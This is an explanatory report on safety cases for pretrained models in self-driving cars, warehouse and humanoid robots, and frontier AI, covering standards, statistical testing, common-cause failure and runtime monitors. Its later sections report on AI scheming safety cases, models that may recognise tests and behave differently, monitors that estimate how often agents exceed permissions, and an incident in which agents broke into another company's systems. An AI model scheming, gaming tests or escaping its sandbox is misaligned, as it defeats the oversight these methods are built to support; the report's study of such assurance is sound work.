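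**Scoping.** The top claim is that the model meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. The car maker knows its car, its roads and its hazard analysis, so it can support this stage itself. The scope would be wider if the driver could tell the car to ignore the officer. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers one pattern for arguing that a car rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones, and breaks each claim down by situation, such as an intersection, a U-turn or reversing. The paper's example system runs in a simulator, so its evidence would not carry over to real streets.

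**Requirements.** The car maker translates "50 metres before the stop line" into something it can measure on the network, such as a "yes" output in at least eight of the last ten frames before that point. AMLAS also expects robustness requirements, which here cover rain, glare, partly hidden people and people without uniforms. Domain experts or a simulation can check whether a model that met these requirements would keep the car safe.

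**Data.** AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The car maker can show this for the 20,000 clips it used in fine-tuning, but not for the pretraining data, because the provider has published only a short summary and a cutoff date. The car maker can test the model for a suspected bias towards American police uniforms, for instance, but not for patterns that nobody has thought of.

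**Learning.** The car maker has to justify the type of model, its parameters and its development process. It lacks the similarity that justified the truck's network in the stop-sign example, so it can only fine-tune several candidates, compare them and keep the best. It can use the provider's benchmark results to choose which candidates to try.

**Verification.** As in the stop-sign example, people outside the development team run the tests, and the verification data include more than the usual share of difficult cases. But the statistical test needs the mix of cases that customers will meet, so the car maker keeps two test sets. One contains the 2,995 encounters in their natural mix, and the other contains hard cases, such as an officer in a raincoat against a low sun.

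The car's computer stores the deployed model's parameters with fewer digits, which can change some answers, so the car maker repeats the tests on that computer. The car maker also records its assumptions, for example about the camera, and monitors whether they hold on the road.

The table marks who can support each claim.

| Stage | Claim | Supported by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The hazard and the roads are described correctly | Integrator | Hazard analysis |
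| Scoping | Drivers correct 99 of 100 misses | Integrator | Trials with drivers |
| Requirements | A model that meets them keeps the car safe enough | Integrator | Expert review, simulation |
| Data | The fine-tuning clips cover the conditions | Integrator | Counts of clips by condition |
| Data | Pretraining taught the model no dangerous pattern | None | |
| Data | No test recording was in the pretraining data | Provider | End date of the data, compared with recording dates |
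| Learning | The base model was a suitable starting point | Provider, in part | Benchmarks, plus the integrator's comparison |
| Verification | The model misses at most 1 in 1,000 | Integrator | 2,995 new encounters without a miss |
| Verification | The model does nothing dangerous outside the tests | None | |
| Deployment | It behaves the same on the car's computer | Integrator | Repeated tests |
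| Deployment | The car maker learns of faults that other customers find | Provider | A promise in the contract |

Two claims in this table have no evidence, and the car maker has to state that in the argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of safety case called Assurance 2.0. The safety case's writers record counterarguments, known as defeaters, and either answer each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The car maker could record "the model may have learned to ignore people without uniforms" as a defeater and answer it with tests, but tests can't answer "the model may have learned something else".

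Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer at the self-driving company Wayve, also criticise AMLAS for demanding evidence that is laborious to produce, concentrating on development, and relying on manual work. The example supports the first criticism, since the evidence for a single row of the table may require 1.5 million kilometres of driving. The second is only partly fair because AMLAS includes monitoring on the road, though Paterson and colleagues list continuous assurance as future work.

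### When the provider issues a new version

Six months later the provider releases a better base model. The car maker can keep the hazard analysis, the requirements, the trials with drivers and the evidence about its own clips if the new model accepts the same images. It has to repeat the fine-tuning, both sets of tests, the false-alarm test and the tests on the car's computer. It also needs the end date of the new model's pretraining data, because recordings made after the old model's end date may be in the new model's pretraining data.

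Because the model only observes, the car maker can replay the recorded encounters instead of driving another 1.5 million kilometres straight away. But each reuse makes the test set weaker evidence. Suppose the car maker tries ten fine-tuned candidates whose true miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. If each has a 5% chance of passing the test without a miss, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. AMLAS addresses this by keeping the verification data away from developers until they consider one model ready for release, and the car maker should add new encounters for each version.

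Prior knowledge about a model can reduce the testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a cautious statistical method in which the company states how sure it already is that the failure rate is low, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reports that this can require far fewer failure-free miles than the standard approach. In the example, suppose the car maker is already 90% sure that the new version misses no more than 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 10% falls on a rate just above the limit of 1 in 1,000. About 830 encounters without a miss would then make the car maker 95% sure that the model meets the limit. If it starts out only 50% sure, it needs about 3,270, more than the ordinary test requires.

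The difference of about 2,400 encounters is one measure of how useful the provider's records are. A list of what changed in the data and which errors the provider found could justify more initial confidence. Good results from the old version justify less confidence than they seem to, because a new base model can introduce new errors.

### Two channels with one backbone

The car maker could also try to make up for the missing evidence by adding a second recognition channel and having the car brake if either channel detects a person. If each channel misses the person in 1 encounter in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person in one encounter in a million.

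That assumption fails if both channels use the same pretrained backbone. The failure of several supposedly independent parts for one shared reason is called common-cause failure. If a fraction β of each channel's misses comes from the backbone and hits both channels at once, the chance that both miss is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 10%, this is 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about 1 in 10,000.

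| Share of misses from the backbone | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |

A 10% share makes the pair about 100 times worse than if the misses were independent. Better fine-tuning hardly helps while the shared misses remain, because they account for almost the whole result.

The share is also hard to measure. In 2,995 encounters, a channel that misses 1 in 1,000 makes about three mistakes, which is too few to show how many the two channels have in common. Showing directly that both channels miss the same encounter no more than once in 10,000 would take 29,956 encounters. The hard test set gives a quicker indication. If each channel misses 200 of 4,000 difficult clips, independent errors should overlap on about 10. An overlap of 30 would suggest a shared cause behind roughly 11% of the misses.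 That cause might be the backbone, but it could also be the same camera, the same labels or clips that are hard for any network. The share may also differ on ordinary streets.

### A monitor or a simpler second channel

The simplest runtime monitor would act on the uncertainty the model reports, but models may not report any. Kim and colleagues gave their models a label for unclear cases, which was the correct answer for 1,200 of the 4,800 items. Qwen2.5-VL used it 16 times, three other models never used it, and GPT-4o used it 1,276 times. The car maker would have to train its model to report uncertainty, as Nguyen and colleagues did with driving questions, and then test whether it does so in the right scenes.

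A monitor that applies a written rule does not rely on the model's explanations being true. Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. The car maker could require the model, once it has reported an officer, to keep reporting the officer until the car has passed or the driver has taken over. If the model breaks the rule, the car can stop, switch to a backup, or carry on more cautiously. Carrying on suits a car with a driver, who can be warned while the car slows down.

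False alarms limit what a monitor can do on its own. Yang and Wang found none in 100 ordinary scenes, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, a car that crosses 50 junctions a day would brake unnecessarily nearly twice a day. Rules that check the model's answers also can't help if the model never reports the officer.

A simpler separate channel can catch that case. Suppose the car has lidar, and an ordinary program treats anyone who stands in the carriageway near a junction for two seconds as possibly directing traffic. The program doesn't use uniforms or gestures, and it misses 1 officer in 20, mostly those standing on the kerb. If its misses are independent of the model's, they both miss the same 1 officer in 20,000. This crude channel therefore helps twice as much as the more accurate second network built on the same backbone.

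The car maker should take the extra safety from the lidar channel without relaxing the requirement on the model. If the two channels missed officers independently, miss rates of 1 in 20 for the lidar and 1 in 50 for the model would together meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. Showing those rates at 95% confidence would take only 59 and 149 encounters without a miss. But suppose the model misses 1 in 50, and 10% of those misses are officers hidden behind a parked van, where the lidar cannot see them either. Both channels then miss the same officer in at least 1 in 500 encounters, and the system fails the requirement although each channel passed its own test.

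| Gap in the argument | Rule-based monitor | Separate lidar channel |
|---|---|---|
| The model never reports the officer | Does not help | Catches most cases |
| The model reports the officer, then loses them | Catches it | Catches most cases |
| The camera image is dark or damaged | Helps if it also checks the image | Unaffected |
| Pretraining taught the model a dangerous pattern | Helps only if the pattern breaks a rule | Helps if the pattern causes misses |
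| The model brakes for no reason | Helps little | Does not help, and adds false alarms |

The lidar channel is the better use of resources for reducing misses, which are the main hazard. The monitor needs so few resources that the car maker has little reason to leave it out. The lidar program would also react to people waiting on a traffic island, so its signal should only slow the car and alert the driver.

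Neither remedy supplies evidence about the pretraining, so that row of the table still reads "none". The car maker can argue instead that a dangerous pattern would usually have to get past both the lidar channel and an attentive driver before anyone got hurt. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, hold that some uncertainty will always remain for such systems, and that companies should be open about how strong each claim is and revise the argument as they learn more. Here the car maker would probably start by revising the estimate that drivers correct 99 of 100 misses, because the argument depends more on that estimate than on any test of the model.

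## Which rules apply when a pretrained model controls a robot?

Makers of warehouse, service and humanoid robots have to combine several documents. ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to series-production road vehicles, and UL 4600 leaves the requirements for particular products to other standards. The nearest general guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and safety functions in any industry. It identifies no accepted way to rely on the most complex networks for safety, so robot makers usually put a conventional safety controller around the model.

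### What the vehicle documents offer

A robot maker cannot claim conformity with ISO/PAS 8800, but it can borrow its methods for datasets, testing and assurance arguments. The contents list of ISO's 2024 draft also includes a worked example of STPA, a hazard analysis that covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts. STPA suits a robot arm, which may carry out a harmful command with no part broken. The robot maker has to set its own risk targets, because automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) depend on driving situations and on whether the people involved can avert harm.

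UL described the 2022 edition of UL 4600 as a general framework that uses light road vehicles as its example. A delivery robot on a pavement meets many of the same hazards as a car, so many of the prompts apply to it. The standard is less useful for a robot that handles objects, because its scope excludes a product's specific function, such as cleaning surfaces or delivering fragile cargo, and mechanical hazards such as pinch points and sharp edges. UL intends separate product standards to cover these and, where useful, to refer to UL 4600.

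### Usage levels and technology classes

In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published TR 5469, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report's example scheme classifies AI by usage level and technology class. Usage level is how directly the AI can affect a safety function. Technology class is how far known methods can show that the AI has the properties safety requires.

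Suppose a company builds a warehouse robot with two arms on a wheeled base. A bought-in vision-language-action model moves boxes between shelves. A laser scanner and a separate conventional controller stop the robot when somebody comes too close. The company could use AI in several places, each with its own usage level:

| Use of AI | Usage level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A vision-language model watches for people and stops the robot by itself | A1 | The AI makes a safety decision |
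| A network checks whether the scanner's window is dirty and informs a technician | A2 | The AI is part of the safety system but only diagnoses |
| A model generates the code of the stop function during development | B1 | The AI shapes a function that will make decisions |
| A model sorts test reports during development | B2 | The AI makes no decision for the function |
| The vision-language-action model moves the arms, and its behaviour changes how often the scanner has to act | C | The AI affects the safety function indirectly |
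| The same model runs behind barriers that keep it from affecting the safety function | D | The AI has no effect on the safety function |

The technology class depends on which part of the model the company is assessing. The software libraries that multiply the matrices can be Class I, because existing safety standards cover ordinary code. A deep network is more likely to be Class II, where existing standards need additional methods, or Class III, where no known methods are sufficient. A small network that only reports whether a person is present could be Class II, since the company can write a requirement and statistically test the network against it. A vision-language-action model is probably Class III, because it produces continuous movements for tasks nobody has fully listed and the company knows little about its pretraining.

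The scheme has no solution for a Class III model at levels A1 to C, so a company can use one only at level D, where it applies the existing safety standards to everything around the model. The robot maker therefore has good reason to aim for level D, but giving the scanner a separate computer is not enough to reach it. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate, meaning how often the safety function has to act.

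The demand rate matters because no safety function is perfect. Suppose the stop function misses one person in 10,000, perhaps because the person is crouching behind a pallet. If a conventional program moves the arms and the stop function acts once a week, it will miss someone about every 190 years. If the vision-language-action model makes the stop function act 20 times a day, it will miss someone about every 16 months. To argue for level D, the company would also have to limit the model's behaviour, for example with a simple program that blocks any movement above a set speed or outside a marked area.

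Level D also has the advantage of being the only level at which the scheme allows a model to keep learning while in operation. At the other levels, all training has to take place during development, so a robot that adjusts its own parameters on the warehouse floor would not meet their requirements.

### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covering requirements, guidance and examples. The requirements are the main change, because a customer or assessor can check a company against them. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, companies are to use the first part together with the safety standards that already apply to their product, so a robot maker would still need a robot standard.

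The work is not finished. The group registered the part containing the examples as a new project in May 2024. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

BSI describes the drafters as a joint group of ISO and IEC's AI committee and the IEC committee for functional safety. One participant, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that the group was moving towards explaining safety management to AI developers, including how to manage requirements and versions and how to prove that a concept works. He thought that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to defend the choice after an accident, but that one day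 an engineer might have to defend not having used it.

### Standards for the robot itself

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its integration into a workplace. ISO revised both parts in 2025. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, Part 2 now includes the force and pressure limits for robots that work beside people, which used to be in a separate specification. These limits apply whatever software moves the arm, including a pretrained model.

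BSI explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around; that ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes self-balancing robots; and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. None of the three therefore fully covers a humanoid robot in a warehouse.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to close this gap. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under review, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A second part will deal with integration. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, reports a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, which would put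 publication around the middle of 2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027. A humanoid that moves from a warehouse to a shop or a home would fall outside the new standard, and its maker would have to use other standards, such as ISO 13482.

In North America, UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. UL Solutions designed UL 3115, which covers AI-based products, for use alongside standards for particular products, so a company could have a service robot assessed under UL 3300 for its physical construction and under UL 3115 for how the company developed and oversees the AI. Unlike UL 4600, which a panel of outside experts approved by vote, UL 3115 is an Outline of Investigation, a set of criteria that UL uses for its own assessments.

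The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding law and will apply from January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components and built-in safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The maker of the warehouse robot would probably need such an assessment if the vision-language model were responsible for stopping near people. The rule would not cover the model if a conventional scanner did the stopping and the model only moved boxes. The wording is ambiguous about whether the rule covers a network that learned in a data centre and no longer changes once it is in the robot.

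The Regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Conventional software can easily enforce the movement space, but keeping the machine to a defined task is harder, particularly when a robot is marketed as able to do almost anything customers ask.

### What Google DeepMind says about Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind released three robot models on 30 July 2026. Gemini Robotics 2 and the smaller Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 are vision-language-action models that move the robot. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a vision-language model that plans the steps of a task and directs them. Any developer can use ER 2 through an API, but only selected partners can use the other two.

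In the launch post *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) described ER 2 as Google's safest robotics model so far. It can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if somebody comes too close, which she called "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards". But standards for collaborative robots require a stop function with proven reliability. Google DeepMind's earlier page on the same ability in its models, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, stated that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It added that the company had not tested the models on every make of robot and that safe use was the user's responsibility.

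The terms for ER 2 are stricter. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including healthcare, transportation and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, this last category could cover most robots heavy enough to hurt someone. An integrator would need to ask Google whether a warehouse robot with a separate safety controller is allowed.

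Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is more specific about what the integrator has to add. Google evaluated the model mainly on robots that stand still and use two arms, and treats the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control as outside the scope of that evaluation. The wheeled warehouse robot would therefore need its own tests. The company recommends three kinds of protection:

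- An embodied reasoning model, such as ER 2, judges whether an action makes sense and is safe.
- Conventional low-level controllers plan collision-free paths and control balance and force.
- Functional safety mechanisms suited to the particular hardware provide the remaining protection.

The first recommendation seems to conflict with the ER 2 card, which prohibits safety-critical use. The two are compatible if the integrator uses ER 2 as an extra layer and the robot would be acceptably safe without it. The safety case should then take no credit for ER 2. Even then, On-Device 2 and ER 2 could have common-cause failures. On-Device 2 is based on Google's Gemma models and ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their training data may overlap.

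The On-Device card mentions that Google tracked collision rates but gives no figures for them. It does report that, after adaptation to a new robot called Dexmate, the model completed 75.6% of its tasks at best, against 33.3% for the previous version. A failed task is not necessarily dangerous, but a robot that fails one task in four will sometimes drop or misplace things, and the integrator has to find out what happens when it does.

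### How well models recognise physical danger

Google DeepMind also publishes tests of whether models understand physical danger. One of them, ASIMOV-2.0, includes written scenarios based on real injury reports, videos of developing hazards, and instructions about the limits of a particular robot body. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of an injury report about a three-year-old who had a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

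*ARC* (2026) reports that every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. Newer models have replaced all three, and Google reports significant gains for ER 2 on its safety benchmarks. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced the test, reports that training a model to reason before answering also improved results. It presents closing the remaining gaps as a step towards industrial standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1.

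That step is very large. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by their dangerous failures per hour, and performance level d, a common level for robots, allows fewer than one per million hours. If a robot met one relevant constraint an hour and violated 30% of them, its failure rate would be 300,000 times the limit. The benchmark cases are probably harder than an ordinary hour's work, so the real difference may be smaller. Even a model that violated only 1% would exceed the limit by a factor of 10,000.

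### The safety controller and its limit

The usual remedy is a conventional controller that can override the learned model, like the steering limiter in BMW's lane-keeping example. The warehouse robot's scanner measures the distance to the nearest person many times a second, and the controller stops the robot when that distance falls below a minimum.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while an arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The controller takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop. In those 0.5 seconds, the person covers 0.8 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and about 0.2 metres while braking. The minimum distance is therefore 1.1 metres, plus a margin for measurement errors.

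Stopping a humanoid safely is harder because cutting the power, which stops an ordinary arm, may make the humanoid fall over. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit somebody about 1.7 metres away as it falls, so a distance of 1.1 metres would be too short. The controller has to keep the robot balanced while it stops, or bring it down in a controlled way. The balance software then becomes part of the safety argument, and if that software is also a learned model, the integrator again has to justify relying on a learned model for safety, which the controller was supposed to make unnecessary.

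Even a perfect stop function protects only against contact, not against a task that is itself dangerous. A service robot could move slowly and keep well away from everyone, yet still put a pill case within a child's reach, pour a cleaning product into a drinking bottle or put a cloth on a hot stove. Limits on force do not cover every contact either, because a push that is harmless from a padded hand can injure someone when the hand holds a knife. Google's first robotics report, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), lists not pointing a knife at a person among the rules a robot should know, and relies on the learned model to follow it.

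TR 5469 describes technical "supervisors" that validate or approve a system's decisions, but notes that they are sometimes not feasible, for example when the decisions are highly complex. A human supervisor can also make things worse. In the report's example, a driver unaware of black ice takes over from a car because it seems to be driving too carefully.

Integrators can test for some of these dangers before deployment. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) records what a robot model does in existing simulated tasks and checks the recording against formal safety rules. The robot has to satisfy every rule that applies, so completing a task unsafely does not count simply as a success. However, the simulated scenes contain no people, and the benchmark would need additional signals to detect closeness to a person, burns or spilled liquids. It would therefore miss the pill case, the cleaning product and the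 hot stove.

A simpler measure is to restrict the robot's tasks. The warehouse robot could handle only boxes with a barcode on an approved list, and a conventional program could check the barcode before the arm lifts anything. This prevents the robot from picking up a knife or an unlabelled chemical, regardless of what the model has learned. *ARC* makes the related point that a benchmark cannot settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site, and proposes additional layers for that purpose. Restricting tasks has little effect on a warehouse, because most of the work there is moving known boxes. In a home it would remove much of the reason for using a foundation model, and the integrator would have to rely more on the model's judgement of danger, which has the weakest evidence behind it.

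## What could frontier AI developers take from these standards?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, already use the term "safety case", but what they publish gives little help to a company that wants to build a model into a machine. The vehicle standards could supply some of what is missing, such as written conditions under which a claim about a model holds, test results tied to a version, and field measurements that can show a claim to be wrong. The standards offer much less against misuse and loss of control, the main focus of those developers' own policies.

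### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) separates two kinds of safety work. Upstream safety concerns the general model regardless of its use, such as whether it can evade human control or explain how to build a bomb. Downstream safety concerns a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather.

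They argue that downstream analysis remains essential because the harm from a model's mistake depends on where the mistake happens. They also expect downstream methods to adapt, and they think each side can learn from the other. Vehicle and aircraft engineers know about common-cause failures, which matter for the guardrails around a model. If a filter on requests and a filter on answers each miss 1 harmful exchange in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss 1 in 10,000. If 5% of each filter's misses come from a shared weakness, perhaps because both filters run on the same base model, both miss about 1 in 1,700.

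Integrators can also learn from people who study general models. A company that fine-tunes a language model to plan voyages for autonomous ships, for example, needs their knowledge of such models' abilities and limits. McDermid and colleagues propose guidance on classes of deviation from intent, or ways a model's behaviour can depart from what people wanted, and their causes. A ship's engineers could then go through each class and ask how an invented water depth or a forgotten instruction would affect a voyage plan.

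Differences in vocabulary make this exchange harder. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), the AI community uses "safety" for a wide range of harms, while engineers of critical systems use it for harm a system may do to its environment and use "security" for harm the environment may do to the system. A car maker reading the safety chapter of a system card may therefore find mostly what it would call security, such as resistance to manipulation.

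### A robot maker looking for a component safety case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) makes the most specific proposal for frontier developers. It describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. It requires that faults in the agent's code carry a very low risk of injury and cause less than $10 million in losses.

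Google DeepMind had published a safety case in 2025 about scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The case argued that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm in this way. The team tried to use it as a component safety case, a safety argument for one part that integrators can build into their own, and ran into three problems:

- The claim covered only use inside Google, where the argument could rely on Google's own oversight. A customer gets the model without that oversight.
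- The team's reading of "severe harm" was more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. The claim could be true while RobotCorp lost $500 million.
- Several known counterarguments had no answer. For instance, the human scores used for comparison were noisy, and the comparison between model and people reversed on two of the five tasks.

Google had not written the case for customers, so the first two problems are not faults in it. They show what a customer would need instead. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers deliver a component safety case with each frontier model, containing:

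- **Safety application conditions**, the stated conditions of use under which the claim holds, and the duties they place on the integrator. The term comes from the railway standard EN 50129, and the assumptions of use in ISO 26262 serve the same purpose.
- **Failure and reliability analysis**, which lists the ways the model can fail or be attacked and helps the integrator judge how serious and how likely each one is.
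- **Evaluation data** in a form that an integrator can use in its own argument, valid only for an identified configuration of the model.

They call this the kind of justification "provided in every other safety-critical market". That overstates the contrast with cars, because ISO 26262 also has a route for existing software that comes with little safety evidence. The evidence for the proposal is also thin. It is a by-product of a twelve-week role-play about whether decision-makers understand the safety cases they approve, and one member of the team had also led a critical review of Google's case. But their observation that frontier developers do not currently offer component safety cases doesn't depend on the role-play.

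### Safety cases that start too late

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the success of safety cases in fields such as nuclear power and aviation supports using them for frontier AI only if the techniques behind that success are adopted too. Researchers who propose safety cases for frontier AI cite this success as support.

Their main criticism is that frontier safety cases don't cover the system's whole life cycle. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its development, and testing it by throwing birds into it is one step among many. Frontier safety cases tend to start with a finished model, test it, and argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing dangerous. Without a record of earlier decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms what the company had already decided.

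Feakins and colleagues give a worked example about a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model gains this ability because its pretraining data cover relevant topics, and a developer cannot remove all such material from a dataset that large. The developer therefore trains the model with human feedback to refuse such requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Some risk remains, and training on human feedback can also make the model more inclined to flatter its users. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The example sets out these steps as an argument covering development, deployment and the period afterwards. Feakins and colleagues assembled it from published research to show the form of such an argument, so it does not establish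 that any real model is safe.

Developers have since moved in this direction. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and described safety cases as "an aspirational north star". By November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This answers part of the criticism, but customers can build on a safety case only if the developer publishes it.

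Cars and frontier AI also differ in where their safety requirements come from. A car part's ASIL comes from a hazard analysis, and ISO 26262 prescribes methods for each level. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define their own comparable levels, based on what a model can do. Feakins and colleagues consider the lack of industry standards from which to derive requirements one of the most significant difficulties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, but that standard covers how a company manages its AI work, so it doesn't supply an error rate for a model to meet.

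In their other paper, *What's Your Context*, Feakins and colleagues look for methods in general-purpose AI research that could help engineers who integrate closed general-purpose models into products such as clinical assistants and systems that explain a self-driving car's decisions. They build on the framework in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which treats safety as a matter for the whole system in its setting. Across their two papers, they ask frontier developers to learn safety engineering and safety engineers to learn how general models behave.

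### Stated conditions of use

In a system card, safety application conditions could be a short table. The example below is for an invented coding agent, with invented numbers.

| Claim | Conditions | What the customer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to exceed its permissions in at most 1 of 100,000 sessions | Only the 12 tools used in the tests; sessions under four hours | The list of tools and the time limit |
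| At most 1 in 500 code changes omits a required limit on motor speed | Changes under 300 lines, in C, with the limit written in the task description | Size, language and task template |
| No claim | Code that goes into a machine without a separate test | That such a test exists |

The last row may be the most useful one, because it tells a robot maker where it has to supply the whole argument itself.

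Current documents contain parts of such a table. Google DeepMind's card for its On-Device robot model lists the kinds of robot the company mainly tested and recommends extra protection. Acceptable use policies mostly consist of prohibitions, which protect the provider but don't give the customer conditions it can show an assessor it has met.

Providers have reason to be wary of making numerical claims, since a wrong one can lead to a lawsuit. They could start by offering them to customers who pay for the assurance, much as chip makers sell particular products with a safety manual.

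### Evidence tied to a version

Identifying the tested configuration is probably the easiest practice to borrow, because the developer already knows which model it tested. Barrett and colleagues report the objection that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a model abilities that the tested version lacked. The configuration therefore has to include the system prompt, tools and safety filters as well as the parameters.

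RobotCorp's draft safety case is an example of how an integrator would use this information. Its claim is valid for three months. If the company moves from Gemini 2.5 to a later version, the agent is no longer allowed to add code to the product until RobotCorp has validated the new version.

A system card could identify the model version beside each result, so that readers know whether the tested model is the one they can buy. Some outside reports already give part of this information. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported that OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a "railfree" version. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside testers of the older o3 model received early checkpoints and final launch candidates. Both are worth testing, but a result from an early checkpoint gives an integrator only a hint of how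 the released model will behave.

Updates cause the same problem later. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports need updating, and to revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. That is sensible for the developer, but a robot maker cannot wait six months to learn that the agent it tested has changed.

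### Indicators that show a claim has failed

A frontier developer is better placed than a car maker to use safety performance indicators, the measurements used to check whether a safety case still holds in service. A model on the developer's servers may handle millions of sessions a week for thousands of customers, so even rare failures show up quickly. The developer loses this advantage when customers download the model or when privacy terms prevent it from examining their sessions.

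Suppose a developer claims that its agent tries to exceed its permissions in at most 1 of 100,000 sessions. At 10 million sessions a week, the claim allows for about 100 attempts a week. To interpret its monitor's alerts, the developer also needs to know what share of attempts the monitor catches, which it can estimate by planting known attempts. If the monitor catches 60%, about 60 genuine alerts a week are consistent with the claim, while 240 would point to roughly 400 attempts. If it catches only 6%, 60 genuine alerts would point to about 1,000 attempts, ten times the claimed limit.

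Published practice covers the monitoring part of this. OpenAI reports that it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal setting where they use tools. It also writes that the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems, showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. The incident disproved a safety assumption, and a safety performance indicator is meant to do that before an accident happens, for example by counting how often agents probe the sandbox and comparing the count with a limit the company set in advance.

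Legal reporting duties start later still. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. Both periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved, so these reports cannot replace a measurement that gives warning before anyone is hurt.

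### Checklists of known pitfalls

UL 4600's prompts collect mistakes that people have already made or foreseen. The counterarguments that Barrett and colleagues list for Google's case and for RobotCorp's draft would make a good start on a similar list for frontier models:

- The model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.
- Two pieces of evidence may depend on the same kind of test, so that one flaw undermines both.
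- Tests may compare the model with people, while the model uses strategies that no person would.
- The model may act faster than anyone can respond.

The exercise also showed why such a list should draw on other fields. When the team compared its draft with British government guidance on insider risk (the danger from trusted employees), it found hazards it had missed, such as an AI system influencing employees or helping a malicious person reach systems and data.

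Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, which record each hazard and what the company did about it. Frontier developers already publish evaluations and system cards that contain much of this material. A log would carry each hazard over from one model's card to the next, so readers could notice if a hazard disappeared without explanation.

The existing lists for frontier AI developers each come from a single organisation. OpenAI's initial guidelines for training cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains how to analyse whether a developer's own agents could do serious harm without being caught. UL 4600, by contrast, was voted on by a panel of outside experts, and a company that claims conformity has to consider every prompt in the standard.

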